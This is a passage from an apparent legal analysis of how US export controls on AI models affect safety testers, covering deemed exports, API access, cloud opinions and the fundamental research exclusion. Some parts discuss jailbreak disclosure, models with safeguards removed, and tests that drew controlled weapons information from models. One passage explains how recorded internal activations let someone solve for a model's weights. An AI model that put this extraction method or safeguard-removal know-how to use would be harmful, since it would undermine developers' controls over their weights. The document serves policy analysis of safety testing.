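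An item stays in the category for one year. BIS can extend this twice, by a year each time, if the government has proposed the same control to a multilateral body such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls. Any further extension requires the head of BIS to find that it serves national security or foreign policy. A model entered in January 2027 would normally leave the category by January 2030, with or without a permanent entry to replace it. The June letter had no end date, though three years is still a long time in AI.

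The 0Y521 category requires a license for every country except Canada, and the only automatic exception is for official US government use. BIS reviews applications case by case, asking whether the export could upset a region's military balance. An application for a safety test by AISI should do much better under that review than under a presumption of denial. BIS can also add exceptions for a particular item if Defense and State agree, so it could write one for outside evaluators when it lists a model. Nobody can challenge a 0Y521 classification through BIS's ordinary appeals process, though BIS encourages people to send it information.

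### The routes compared from a tester's side

| | 4E091 (never enforced) | 0Y521 | June 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria | Published training threshold, adjusted for open-weight models | Published description of the item | Two named models, no threshold |
| Notice | Four months before compliance | From publication | None |
| Comment | After the rule took effect | Advisory committees see the draft; anyone may write to BIS | None |
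| Standing exceptions | Organizations from allied countries; permanent employees | US government use, plus any BIS adds | US government use, under 744.22 |
| License applications | Accounts differ | Case by case | Presumption of denial under 744.22 |
| Ways to contest | Ask BIS to classify the model | No appeal of the classification | A lawsuit; the one customer suit ended without a ruling |

Published criteria probably help testers most, because testers can plan around them. A university group that knew the next model would exceed a threshold could apply for licenses months ahead, or ask the developer for a form of access that didn't need one. Under 4E091, a developer could work out its model's status from BIS guidance and from technical opinions by CAISI's predecessor and the Energy Department, but nobody could have predicted the June order from a published rule.

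The right to comment has limited value, because BIS put 4E091 into effect before asking for comments and maintains that it can issue final rules without asking for any. A published entry still lets outsiders see the terms and argue for changes, and its exceptions cover people BIS does not know about. In June, by contrast, exemptions depended on being on a list that the Commerce Secretary approved.

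A threshold based on training measures how much computing went into a model, not what the model can do, so it can catch a harmless system and miss a dangerous one. A letter avoids this weakness because it can respond to an actual finding. That is a good reason to keep letters for emergencies, preferably with a time limit and a published rule afterward.

### The position in December 2026

With 4E091 gone, the control list has no entry written for model weights. No court has ruled against Commerce's use of is-informed letters, so the department could send another at any time. A developer about to release a model cannot look up what level of capability would prompt a letter.

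The government can also restrict a model without imposing a license requirement. According to Mayer Brown, another developer announced on June 26 that it was releasing new models first to a "small group of trusted partners" at the government's request. Outside testers who were not in that group had no access and no license to apply for.

Congress has considered giving BIS clearer authority. The ENFORCE Act, a House bill from 2024, would have let BIS require licenses to export "covered" AI systems. It expired when that Congress ended in January 2025. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, deals with remote access to controlled items and would not itself put models or weights on the list.

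The ENFORCE Act is still a useful guide to how a future bill might affect testers. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls* objects that the Act's definition covered systems that someone "could foreseeably" modify to pose a serious security risk, and that universities might need licenses before their foreign students could use controlled models. The think tank would prefer a narrower law and suggests, among other things, blocking foreign access to the underlying models while letting companies sell applications built on them. That would spare most commercial users, but safety testers would lose access to the models they need to examine.

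## When giving someone access counts as an export

A license requirement on a model applies only to exports of that model. Harvard Law Review reports that the June letter covered both "sending or taking" the models out of the United States and their "release" to a foreign national. Anthropic understood the letter to bar all access by foreign nationals, including someone in Toronto who types a question into a chat window. It is unsettled whether typing that question involves an export. If it doesn't, many foreign testers need no license, because they get only API access.

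### The deemed-export rule

*Part 734* of BIS's EAR defines both kinds of export. Under section 734.13, shipping or transmitting any item out of the United States is an export. The recipient's nationality makes no difference, so an American who flies to London with controlled weights on a laptop has exported them.

The section also covers "releasing or otherwise transferring" technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is called a deemed export. It expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. Source code is the version a programmer writes, and someone who reads it can learn how the program works and write another like it. Running the object code mostly shows what the program does. A Chinese engineer in California can therefore run a program that needs a license for export to China, as long as her employer gives her only the object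 code. Emailing the same object code to Shanghai would be an ordinary export, because the rule on shipments covers every kind of item.

The regulation treats a deemed export as an export to the person's "most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency". A researcher born in Iran who later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. So does a Chinese citizen who became a permanent resident of Canada before coming to the United States on a work visa. BIS's guidance page, *Deemed Exports*, refers more loosely to a person's "country or countries of nationality", but the regulation is binding. When an employer can't work out which country is the most recent, BIS will give an opinion based on the person's family, professional, financial and employment ties.

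A similar rule applies to the technology abroad. If AISI lawfully received controlled weights in London and showed them to an Indian employee there, that would count as a deemed reexport to India unless one of several exemptions for regular employees applied.

### What counts as a release

Section 734.15 describes two ways to release technology or source code. A foreign person can inspect an item in a way that "reveals" the technology or code, or someone can pass it on in conversation or in writing. The word "reveals" matters for AI because a foreign visitor can walk past the servers that hold a model without learning anything about how to build one.

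BIS adopted these definitions in June 2016 and explained in a final rule that year that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. On that reading, a foreign employee who can open a folder of controlled designs has not received them until she opens it.

Under section 734.19, anyone who gives a foreign person a password or decryption key, knowing that it will lead to an unauthorized release, needs the same permission as they would to transfer the technology itself. Section 734.15 also covers an act that releases technology "to yourself", so a foreign tester who used a legitimate account to extract a model's weights would personally be breaking the rule.

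A company can store an unclassified file abroad without it counting as an export if the file has end-to-end encryption that meets federal standards and the company does not intentionally store it in a country under a US arms embargo. Under this provision, a company could keep an encrypted copy of a model's weights on a server in Toronto, but the provision would not cover giving someone there the key.

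### BIS's opinions on cloud computing

BIS has considered remote use of computers several times since 2009, always in opinions written for a particular company. None of those opinions dealt with a general-purpose AI model.

In reply to a company's question, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2009) said that renting out computing power over the internet was not subject to the EAR, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". The provider therefore did not have to ask about its customers' nationality. But the Bureau added that sending customers non-public software, unpublished manuals or unpublished technical instructions could be an export. The condition on manuals and instructions could affect a tester who needs confidential documentation to operate a special interface to a model.

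Under the 2009 facts, customers brought their own programs and data, and the provider could not see what they were running. An important difference is that an AI company supplies the program as well as the computer.

BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) comes closer. Here the company supplied the software, which stayed on a server in the United States. Foreign users sent in their data and got the processed data back without downloading anything, which is almost exactly how an API works. BIS found no export of software, even when a foreign government used controlled encryption software. This is a very favorable precedent for a British agency such as AISI.

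Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* uses Adobe Photoshop to show how odd the result is. A foreign customer gets the same use from the program remotely as from a copy on a local hard drive, yet under the 2014 opinion only the download is an export. The rule depends on what the user receives, regardless of how useful a model is to someone abroad.

BIS left one gap in its 2014 opinion when it wrote that "there may be export of technology in this context" without saying what technology it had in mind. If Commerce calls an AI model "technology" instead of software, it can argue that the opinion never decided whether giving someone access to the model counts as an export.

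A January 2011 opinion differs from these two, though commentators often group them together. It concerned a cloud company's own foreign network administrators, who might see controlled technology that customers had stored. BIS decided that because the company was not the exporter, it was not making a deemed export. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) objected that anyone who gives a foreign national access to controlled technology makes a deemed export, whether or not they are otherwise an exporter. That objection seems right. An AI company has particular reason to be wary of relying on the 2011 opinion, because its foreign engineers can see the company's own weights, not a customer's.

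Lawyers have disagreed about how far to rely on the opinions. DeButts (2014) thought that together they fully explained how a company could legally offer software over the internet to foreign users. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011), writing before the last opinion was issued, warned that the earlier ones covered a limited range of situations and left the customer responsible for compliance. BIS said in 2009 that different facts might lead to different obligations.

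Chinese companies had been renting remote access to restricted chips in other countries. BIS responded with a new rule that requires a license to export the chips if the exporter knows they will go into a data center supplying a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. The license requirement still applies to a physical export, which suggests that BIS was reluctant to declare remote use an export in its own right.

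One part of the rule does come close to licensing a service. Morrison Foerster explains that data centers already serving such customers must get a license within 90 days to continue, or "face future export restrictions". The law firm Wiley concludes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS has materially narrowed its old position without entirely overturning it. The rule does not change the treatment of someone who uses an American model on an American server.

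### The argument that API access is an export

To defend a ban on foreign API users, Commerce would probably rely on some combination of four premises:

1. The model is "technology" as the EAR define it.
2. A company releases or otherwise transfers that technology when it lets a foreign person use the model.
3. Even if one answer reveals little, a large number of answers lets someone copy the model.
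4. Some answers are controlled technology in their own right.

A model's weights come close to the EAR's definition of technology because they are information that a rival would need to run the model. BIS classed them as technology when it wrote ECCN 4E091, and Rozenshtein calls them "the actual technology item itself".

No published rule now classifies model weights as either technology or object code. Most lawyers who have written about the weights treat them as technology, and a developer would be reckless to assume otherwise. The argument for object code is that a model works more like a program than a blueprint. Nobody can learn how to build a model by reading its weights, just as an ordinary reader can't make sense of object code. If the weights legally count as object code, a company could even give a copy to a foreign person inside the United States without making a deemed export.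 But even if the weights are technology, the government has little basis for treating API access as an export, because the weights stay on the company's servers.

To treat a foreign user's access to a model as an export, the government needs to show that using the model reveals it or transfers it in some other way. It could argue that a model's value lies in its ability to answer, and that a foreign user gets the full benefit of that ability. It could also point out that section 734.13 covers "otherwise transferring" technology as well as releasing it, and that "otherwise transferring" may be the broader term.

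The argument against treating access as an export is that a user does not see the model's weights, architecture or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat an exchange of prompts and answers as a release of the model. The 2014 opinion supports that view, because BIS did not treat the benefit of using software as a transfer of the software. The essay also compares the EAR with US sanctions law, under which the Treasury Department already restricts some cloud services to Russia. Sanctions law covers "transactions", a term that fits a service much better than "release" does.

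The government might have a stronger argument under a provision on software keys that BIS added in December 2024. A key that lets someone use a piece of software now needs the same permission as the software. Wiley, in describing BIS's traditional position, also assumes that the remote user does not receive a software license key. An API key is a string of characters that identifies a customer's account and lets the customer send requests, so Commerce could argue that emailing one to someone in Toronto exports a software key.

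One problem with this argument is that BIS seems to have written the provision for license keys that activate a product the customer already has or renew the right to use it. Another is that the provision applies to software and hardware and does not mention technology, so Commerce would have to stop describing the model as technology. No court has considered whether an API key is a software key in this sense, and until one does, testers abroad face a real risk.

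Distillation means training one model on another model's answers to a very large number of questions. Anthropic has often warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this to its models. The Commerce Department could argue that if enough answers transfer a model's abilities, access to the answers amounts to access to the model.

Under the EAR, BIS excludes object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can, slowly and with difficulty, work backward from it to something like the source code. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that if the possibility of such extraction does not make sharing object code a release of source code, the possibility of distillation should not make sharing a model's answer a release of the model.

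The comparison works well for foreign persons in the United States but less well for people abroad, since sending object code abroad is an export. Distillation may also be more practical than reverse engineering, given how much AI companies complain about it, but it produces a different model that imitates the original and does not reveal the original's weights. The premise also fits safety testers poorly, because a developer knows who they are, can see how many requests they send, and can forbid them by contract to train anything on the answers.

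**Answers as technology.** A model's answers may be controlled technology whether or not the model itself is controlled. Instructions for making a controlled radar component, for example, may be controlled whether a model or an engineer wrote them. Sending them to a reader in Toronto is then an ordinary export, and showing them to a foreign person in Boston is a deemed export.

Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* gives the fullest version of this argument, along with some evidence. The Law Reform Institute worked with an expert on the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department's separate export rules for military items. It asked models from four leading American developers plain questions, without jailbreaks, and every model produced information that would likely be controlled in at least one category of weapons or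 military equipment. The institute did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, and it kept the categories secret, so outsiders can't examine the result. The test shows that the problem exists, but not how often ordinary use leads to a controlled answer.

Just Security also argues that the developer is the exporter of such an answer, because the developer controls who can use the model and what safeguards it has. Civil liability under the export rules does not require fault, so a user's jailbreak would not automatically excuse the company. In its 2009 opinion, BIS said that a cloud provider is not the exporter when a customer exports the results of the customer's own computing, which seems to suggest the opposite. But those customers ran their own programs. Just Security's view is more convincing when the company's own model generates the answer.

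There are two good objections to using this premise to ban all foreign access. First, only some answers contain controlled technology, and many repeat published information, which the EAR do not cover. Second, an answer the model has not yet written is at most potential access, which BIS said in 2016 is not a release. Rozenshtein concludes that Commerce would have to defend a blanket ban as a precaution, by showing that the company's filters do not work well enough to stop the dangerous answers.

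BIS noted in 2009 that a narrower rule also requires an American company to get a license for any service it knows will directly help someone make chemical or biological weapons, even if the service itself is outside the EAR. The same requirement applied to missile work in certain countries. The rule depends on what the company knows about the user's purpose, so it would rarely affect a genuine safety test.

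Under current rules, ordinary API use is probably not an export of the model, though a particular answer can be an export of technology. Developers have little reason to test this interpretation, because they face penalties if they wrongly keep an API open but lose only some customers and testers for a while if they wrongly close it.

### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may settle the matter with the *Remote Access Security Act*, which the House passed on January 12, 2026. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items as well as exports, so the government would no longer have to argue that using a model counts as releasing it.

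The bill defines remote access as a foreign person's access, through a network connection, to an item in a different physical location. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary determines that use of the item could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. It covers access that is "purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent", so a company that fails to check who its users are could be liable. The bill keeps the existing intent standard for criminal cases.

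This definition would divide testers differently from the present rules. A French researcher in California who uses a model on a server in Virginia would be accessing it remotely, even though both are in the United States. An American in London would not be, because an American is not a foreign person. A foreign tester using a terminal in the building that houses the servers might fall outside the definition, though the deemed-export rule would still apply to anything the terminal revealed.

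If the bill passed, BIS would still have to write regulations before anyone needed a license. In doing so, it would have to keep the relevant committees of Congress informed about the risk the regulations address, how they address it and how they might affect the economy. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party welcomed the bill as a way to stop adversaries from using AI chips through cloud services. But the bill applies to any item under the Export Control Reform Act, not only chips, and that would include a model that BIS had put under control.

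Rozenshtein infers from the bill that current law does not cover remote use, since the House would otherwise have had no need for it. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because legislators also pass bills to remove doubt, and only the House has passed this bill.

The House passed the bill 369 to 22, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*. It then went to the Senate Banking Committee, which already had a companion bill introduced by Senator David McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, in December 2025. There is no public sign that the committee has acted on either bill. Both will expire when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless it passes them first.

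### Five kinds of access

The table applies the current rules to a model that needs a license for every foreign country and foreign person. It covers only the export of the model itself. Any of the first four kinds of access can also lead to a separate export if the model's answer contains controlled technology.

| Kind of access | What reaches the tester | Is it an export of the model? | Clear or contested |
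|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary API use | Answers | Probably not | Contested |
| API use with safeguards removed | Answers, including ones the safeguards would have blocked | Probably not | Contested |
| Fine-tuning through the company's service | Answers from the altered model | Probably not, if the altered weights stay on the server | Contested |
| Reading internal activity on company servers | Numbers from inside the model, and perhaps details of its design | Possibly; it depends on how much they reveal | Contested |
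| A copy of the weights | The weights | Yes | Clear for a tester abroad; nearly so for a foreign person in the US |

Removing the safeguards does not give the tester any more access to the weights, so the model's export status should stay the same. But a model that no longer refuses requests will more often produce controlled technology, and the developer can't claim that this was unexpected when it removed the safeguards itself.

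Fine-tuning mostly sends information to the company, because the tester uploads training examples and gets back only answers. If the tester can download the altered weights, or a file of the changes to them, the transfer looks more like handing over part of the model. Unpublished instructions for using the service might also count as technology under the reasoning of the 2009 opinion.

Reading internal activity is the hardest of the five to classify, because it can reveal anything from almost nothing to almost everything. Much of a model consists of steps that multiply a list of *n* numbers, *x*, by a grid of weights, *W*, to produce a new list, *y*:

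*y = Wx*

A tester who can save the raw numbers for *n* independent inputs and their outputs can solve these equations for the weights *W*, apart from rounding errors. If *n* is 10,000, a single long book would usually supply enough text. Recovering the weights this way takes far less effort than distillation or reverse engineering would. Commerce would have a strong case that this kind of access reveals the technology, but a weak one if the interface returned only a single score, such as an estimate of how likely the model is to be lying.

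Sending a copy of the weights abroad is an export whether they are technology, source code or object code. Whether giving a copy to a foreign person in the United States also counts as an export depends on whether the weights are technology or a form of object code. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to them is probably a release of technology.

### Three testers

Suppose three people are testing this model together. The first is a Chinese citizen with a green card who works in an office in Boston. The second is an Indian citizen on a US work visa in the same office. The third is a Canadian citizen working from home in Toronto.

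The green-card holder is not a foreign person, despite her Chinese citizenship. The developer can give her any kind of access in Boston, including a copy of the weights, without it counting as an export. She would be exporting the weights herself if she took them to Toronto to work with her Canadian colleague.

The developer needs a license before it gives the Indian tester the weights, because that would be a deemed export to India. If he had become a permanent resident of Canada before moving to Boston, it would be a deemed export to Canada instead. He can probably use the API without a license, unless a court accepts that using it counts as release or the government orders the developer to block him anyway. If he reads the model's internal activity, whether he needs a license depends on how much the interface reveals.

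The developer would need a license to send the weights to the Canadian tester, even if they legally counted as object code. The developer could put an encrypted copy on a machine in her home without exporting the weights, but she would need the key to run the model, and giving it to her would require a license. Her API use is probably not an export either, though the argument about software keys could apply to her but not to her Indian colleague.

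Suppose the model answers a question with detailed instructions for making a controlled type of chemical reactor, and this technology needs a license for India but not for Canada. The woman in Toronto and the green-card holder may both read the answer, but the green-card holder cannot show it to the man at the next desk without a license. The team would have to work out who may see each sensitive answer, and Just Security notes that classifying a single piece of technical information can take an expert hours.

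If the Remote Access Security Act became law and BIS used it to control this model, the Indian and Canadian testers would need permission to use even the ordinary API. The green-card holder could keep using it from Toronto without permission.

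## What the fundamental research exclusion protects

American universities have long relied on the fundamental research exclusion to let foreign students and visitors work on unpublished projects without an export license. The exclusion covers what a project produces, such as a paper or a program, but gives very little protection to a restricted model that someone brings into the project. Where access to such a model counts as an export, a researcher may therefore still need a license.

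### From Reagan's directive to section 734.8

The exclusion goes back to a Cold War dispute over how much American science was reaching the Soviet Union. In 1982 the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation (NSF) sponsored a National Academy of Sciences study, led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. Corson's group found that the Soviets had acquired a substantial amount of American technology, but little of it through universities or open scientific communication.

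In September 1985, the Reagan administration issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), titled *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. Its policy was to leave the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". An agency that wanted to control federally funded research for national security reasons had to classify it, and was to decide whether to do so before awarding the grant. If the research was not classified, the government could restrict it only "as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes".

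*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned that NSDD-189 and its cover memorandum contained a loophole. The directive's exception for statutes is certainly wide, since the Export Control Reform Act is a statute. When a member of the public told BIS that classification was the only lawful way to restrict government-funded research, BIS replied that this was incorrect and that it could control unclassified technology under the EAR. NSDD-189 remains in force as policy, but the EAR determine whether a researcher needs a license.

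The fundamental research exclusion is in section 734.8 of the EAR, and its present wording comes from BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016). Technology or software that arises during fundamental research, or results from it, is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it. To count as fundamental, the research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, its results must be of a kind that people in the field ordinarily publish and share broadly, and the researchers must not have accepted restrictions on it "for proprietary or national security reasons".

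AI safety research easily meets the first condition. Research intended for publication meets the second, whether or not a journal accepts it, according to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*. The third causes most of the difficulty for outside testers, because companies rarely share a confidential model without imposing restrictions.

BIS first proposed to cover only "technology" that came out of research. It added software after thirty-two commenters objected, some arguing that researchers may write their findings in computer language as well as in English. This helps AI researchers a good deal, because much of what they produce is code. A program that scores models on hacking exercises can qualify for the exclusion, and so can the weights of a model that a university trains itself and plans to release. The exclusion does not cover physical goods. In one of BIS's examples, a British and American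 team studying the Marburg virus may exchange methods and results freely but needs a license to ship virus samples to Britain.

### Nonprofits and companies

NSDD-189 dealt with federally funded work at colleges, universities and laboratories. Section 734.8 is broader. BIS's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations: Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) explains that fundamental research also takes place in industry and other institutions, and that its identifying feature is "the intent and freedom to publish". METR and an AI company's own laboratory can therefore both rely on the exclusion for their published evaluations.

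BIS presumes that research at an accredited American university is fundamental, but the presumption fails if the research doesn't meet the definition. Nonprofits get no such presumption, so it helps them to state in writing, before a project begins, that they intend to publish. A security company that tests a model and gives the report only to its client is doing proprietary research, which the exclusion doesn't cover.

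### What goes into the research

The most restrictive part of section 734.8 for AI testers is a note. According to BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the exclusion does not apply to controlled technology or software "released to conduct fundamental research". A developer's weights are an input of this kind. They did not arise from the tester's research, and her intent to publish her findings freely does not change that.

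BIS first drafted a longer note, under which an input was exempt from export controls only if it came from earlier fundamental research. Six commenters complained that this arbitrarily narrowed NSDD-189. BIS shortened the note but kept the principle, explaining that information nobody intends to publish is not fundamental research. It also let some inputs qualify by treating information that a supplier gives to researchers doing fundamental research as published if the supplier intends it to become public.

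One of BIS's examples resembles the situation of a university AI group. A company wants to share proprietary information with university researchers, one of whom is a Chinese citizen. If their agreement lets the university publish the information freely, the EAR do not apply to the sharing. If the agreement forbids publication, the company must find out before sharing anything whether the Chinese researcher needs a license.

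No developer of a closed model will let a university publish the weights, so the weights remain subject to the EAR, as do unpublished details of how the company trained the model. Export controls can therefore restrict access to a closed model even when they don't restrict a paper about it. A French postdoc could read a research group's results, help write the paper and present it in Beijing, yet still need a license before a colleague could give her the weights.

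Mixed teams can therefore still collaborate to some extent. In the earlier example of a ten-person American nonprofit, five members could not receive the weights without permission. If the team is free to publish its findings, the other five can tell them, as testing proceeds, how the model scored and where its safeguards failed. They cannot describe the model's internal design in detail or pass on recordings of its internal activity from which someone could work out the weights, because those would be the controlled input in another form. The five without access could help design the tests and interpret the results, but their colleagues would have to run them.

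The EAR separately exclude information taught in a university's catalog courses and their teaching laboratories. This exclusion lets a professor tell foreign students about unpublished results from her own research, even if the government funded the research. BIS's examples are about lessons, however, so a professor who handed out a developer's controlled weights as coursework would take a considerable risk.

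### What ends the protection

Information that loses the exclusion is subject to the EAR again, but it does not automatically require a license. That depends on what the information is and which country the recipient comes from. Steps for making a chemical weapon would very likely require a license, while a description of an ordinary programming error by the model probably would not.

A **nondisclosure agreement** that covers only the confidential material a developer supplies, such as an internal manual, does not restrict the tester's own findings. If the agreement also covers the findings, the tester has accepted a proprietary restriction on them and loses the exclusion.

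A developer that shares confidential material will usually want to see the paper before publication, and BIS allows this for limited purposes. The sponsor may check that publication won't compromise patent rights, as long as the delay is temporary. It may also check that the researchers have not inadvertently revealed proprietary information that it gave them. But if the sponsor will also consider whether to keep the *new results* as trade secrets, the research no longer qualifies, "even if your voluntary cooperation would be needed", according to BIS. A university can therefore lose the exclusion even if the sponsor never blocks a paper. Once the sponsor has finished its review and left the researchers free to publish everything, the exclusion applies again, and they can share the results even before the paper comes out.

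BIS did not address one kind of delay that is common in safety testing. A tester who finds a jailbreak often agrees to keep it quiet until the developer has fixed it, which has nothing to do with patents. One could argue that the exclusion still applies during this delay. BIS dropped the words "or delay" from its 2015 proposal after a commenter pointed out that publication often waits for reasons unrelated to the sensitivity of the results, and a promise to protect a company's customers is arguably neither proprietary nor about national security. But the tester has still accepted a restriction, so the cautious reading is that the unpublished jailbreak is subject to the EAR until the agreed date. The exclusion covers it after that, because BIS restores protection once all restrictions have expired.

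Accepting limits on nationality also puts the exclusion at risk. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory tells its researchers that they lose the exclusion if they accept citizenship-based restrictions on who may join the team. The regulation is less explicit, since it mentions such limits only as an example of conditions that the government may attach to its funding. If a developer insists on a team without foreign nationals to comply with a license requirement on the weights, a university that agrees may give up the exclusion for its results, which foreign students could otherwise have worked on. It seems safer to restrict only who may handle the weights and leave the rest of the project open.

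BIS is more lenient about conditions set by the US government. Its example is a Defense Department contract that gives the department 90 days to review each paper and the right to approve any foreign team members. Researchers who comply with those conditions can share their results without violating the EAR, but those who ignore them may face export penalties as well as penalties for breach of contract. Researchers also keep the exclusion if they voluntarily submit a paper to government review and respect the outcome, so a university group could let CAISI read a draft. Under LBNL's stricter guidance, a project does not qualify for the exclusion if it needs a sponsor's or the government's approval to publish.

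Researchers can also end the protection themselves. If they leave something out of a paper because they think it is dangerous, BIS treats the omitted part, but not the rest, as subject to the EAR. The decision is not retroactive. A professor who explained a jailbreak to a Chinese student in March and decided in April not to publish it did not violate the EAR in March, but she may need a license to explain it to another Chinese student in May.

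| Term or decision | Status of the team's results |
|---|---|
| Company checks the draft for confidential information it supplied | Excluded from the EAR, apart from anything it deletes |
| Company delays the paper briefly to protect a patent | Excluded |
| Company may keep new findings secret | Subject to the EAR until it clears them |
| Team waits while the company fixes a flaw | Unclear during the wait, excluded afterward |
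| Company bars foreign nationals from the project | Doubtful |
| US government reviews the paper or approves foreign team members | Excluded if the team complies and may publish |
| Researchers withhold a dangerous passage | Excluded, apart from that passage |

### Whether a public model is a published one

Section 734.7 excludes published technology and software from the EAR. Something is published when the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination", for example from a library, at an open conference or on a public website. Copyright does not count as such a restriction. The section makes exceptions for certain encryption software and for files that let a machine produce a gun, but not for AI models.

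Open-weight models fit this definition well, because anyone can download them and pass them on. One commenter on the 2015 proposal called internet posting a loophole, because a site might be obscure and the material might not stay up long. BIS confirmed the rule but conceded that the definition does not address information posted by someone other than its rightful owner, and it left such cases to other laws. A tester who finds stolen weights online may therefore not be free to share them.

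Closed models that the public can use are harder to classify. Harvard Law Review suggests that section 734.7 gave Anthropic "a plausible out" from the June order, because the section covers widely disseminated software. Fable 5 had been available to the general public, and BIS lists subscriptions that anyone can buy as a way of publishing. BIS's advice on factory tours also supports the argument. If a tour is truly open to everyone, including competitors, for a fee reasonably related to its cost, any technology that visitors learn from it may count as published.

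Anthropic's customers received answers from Fable 5, not the model itself. They could not copy the model or share it, so it is hard to say that they could disseminate it further. The comparison with a factory tour also fails if a developer's terms restrict how competitors may use the service.

The argument is more convincing as a reply to Commerce's position. If answering a prompt reveals a model, Anthropic revealed Fable 5 to the world on June 9 and had arguably published it before the letter arrived. Otherwise, the earlier test for a release is not met, and letting a foreign person in the United States use the model was not a deemed export. Commerce could answer that a contractual right to use a service does not include a right to pass on the technology. The argument also does not apply to Mythos 5, which only selected partners had received.

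### Four research projects

Suppose again that BIS requires a license to give a certain closed model to any foreign person.

A Chinese doctoral student in Michigan who downloads an open-weight model to study why its safeguards fail needs no export license. The weights are published, and BIS says that a foreign student may work in a laboratory without a license if the research is fundamental and the information given to the researchers is also meant for publication. She should still check the model's own license, because a ban on passing copies to others may go beyond ordinary copyright, and the weights might then not count as published. If she trains the model on dangerous biology and her professor decides not to release the altered version, its weights come under the EAR. Nothing on the control list now requires an export license for them as model weights, but that could change.

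A university team in Texas tests the closed model under an agreement that lets the developer read the paper and delete its secrets. Whether the research keeps the exclusion depends on how the agreement defines a secret. If it means documents that the developer supplied and marked as confidential, BIS allows the review, and the team can discuss its findings with anyone. If it means everything the team learns from the model, the developer can suppress new results, and the research loses the exclusion. Some findings fit neither definition neatly. For example, the team might work out from its experiments how many layers the model has, which the developer regards as a trade secret but never told them. The developer never "furnished" that number, so if it can delete it, it controls a research result. Under either definition, the developer needs a license before it gives a foreign member of the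 team confidential technology that requires one.

Suppose an American nonprofit publishes a report on a frontier model's answers to questions about biological weapons, and leaves out the most dangerous answers. If the nonprofit chose to make the cuts itself, the published report is not subject to the EAR, but the omitted answers are. It may want to send the full version to AISI in London, whose staff would be best able to judge how serious the answers are. That would be an export, and would need a license if the information is controlled for Britain. Publishing everything would have avoided this problem, but a safety researcher should not publish such material. If the model's developer ordered the cuts under a general right to withhold results, the nonprofit would have had to treat all its findings as subject to the EAR until the developer cleared them.

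Suppose an Indian researcher on a work visa joins a university project in Boston, and a model's developer offers her a copy of the weights. The exclusion doesn't cover the weights, because the developer is supplying them for the research and nobody may publish them. This is true even though she intends to publish every result and the university has accepted no restrictions on the results. She needs a license or some other permission to receive the weights, but not to publish her finished paper.

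### Pressure to narrow the exclusion

BIS has not changed section 734.8 since 2016, and the summary of its November 2026 chip rule, which amends the same part of the EAR, does not mention the exclusion. The pressure has come from Congress and research funding agencies, and most of it concerns Chinese partners. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) describes "cracks" in the old premise that openness is an advantage, and suggests they could lead to stricter export controls.

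In 2025 the House of Representatives included the SAFE Research Act in its annual defense bill. According to COSSA's *ICYMI*, a notice from an association of social science organizations, the act would have ended funding for universities and researchers that worked with "hostile foreign entities" on a Defense Department list. To become eligible again, they would have had to cut those ties for at least five years. John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, sponsored the act. The American Institute of Physics quoted him as saying that such collaborations "empower China's military and exploit research paid for by American taxpayers".

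The universities did not dispute that the government should forbid some partnerships. In a joint letter of October 15, 2025, the Association of American Universities (AAU) and APLU, which represents public and land-grant universities, argued that Americans gain more from keeping other collaborations, including some with China, than from ending them all. They also objected to how much researchers would have to disclose, including gifts of any value, conferences, mentoring and personal travel. In a letter that AAU published, other higher education groups called the act "problematically broad" and said that it duplicated existing rules. STM and AAP (2025), two publishers' associations, said that it would weaken the country's security by restricting the exchange of knowledge.

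Congress left the act out of the final law. It also dropped a proposal that, according to Mayer Brown, would have made universities track certain researchers who had left after doing Pentagon-funded work on items subject to the EAR. It did extend an existing limit on Pentagon money for fundamental research. AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes this limit as restricting funds if a researcher receives support from an institution on the Pentagon's "1286 list", which names foreign institutions that the department considers a security risk.

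A similar funding ban returned in June 2026 as a draft amendment to the next defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) would bar federal research money from supporting a collaboration with an organization on any of more than a dozen government lists, or with an individual "associated with" such an organization. Collaboration would include writing a paper together, sharing software and jointly supervising a student. The draft does not define "associated", so a professor could not be sure whether it covered a visiting student from a listed Chinese university. It exempts the use of publicly available data and software, so a federally funded group could keep studying a listed Chinese company's open-weight model, but not with the company's engineers. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed their versions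 of the defense bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

The NSF acted without waiting for Congress. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) reported in July that the agency would no longer fund collaborations with listed organizations or their employees, having previously decided case by case. The White House has been more welcoming to foreign researchers in general. Its August science strategy promised to attract and keep top global talent in fields that matter to national security, and to seek new ways to protect research (Graham, 2026, *White House S&T strategy calls for new approaches to safeguard US research*).

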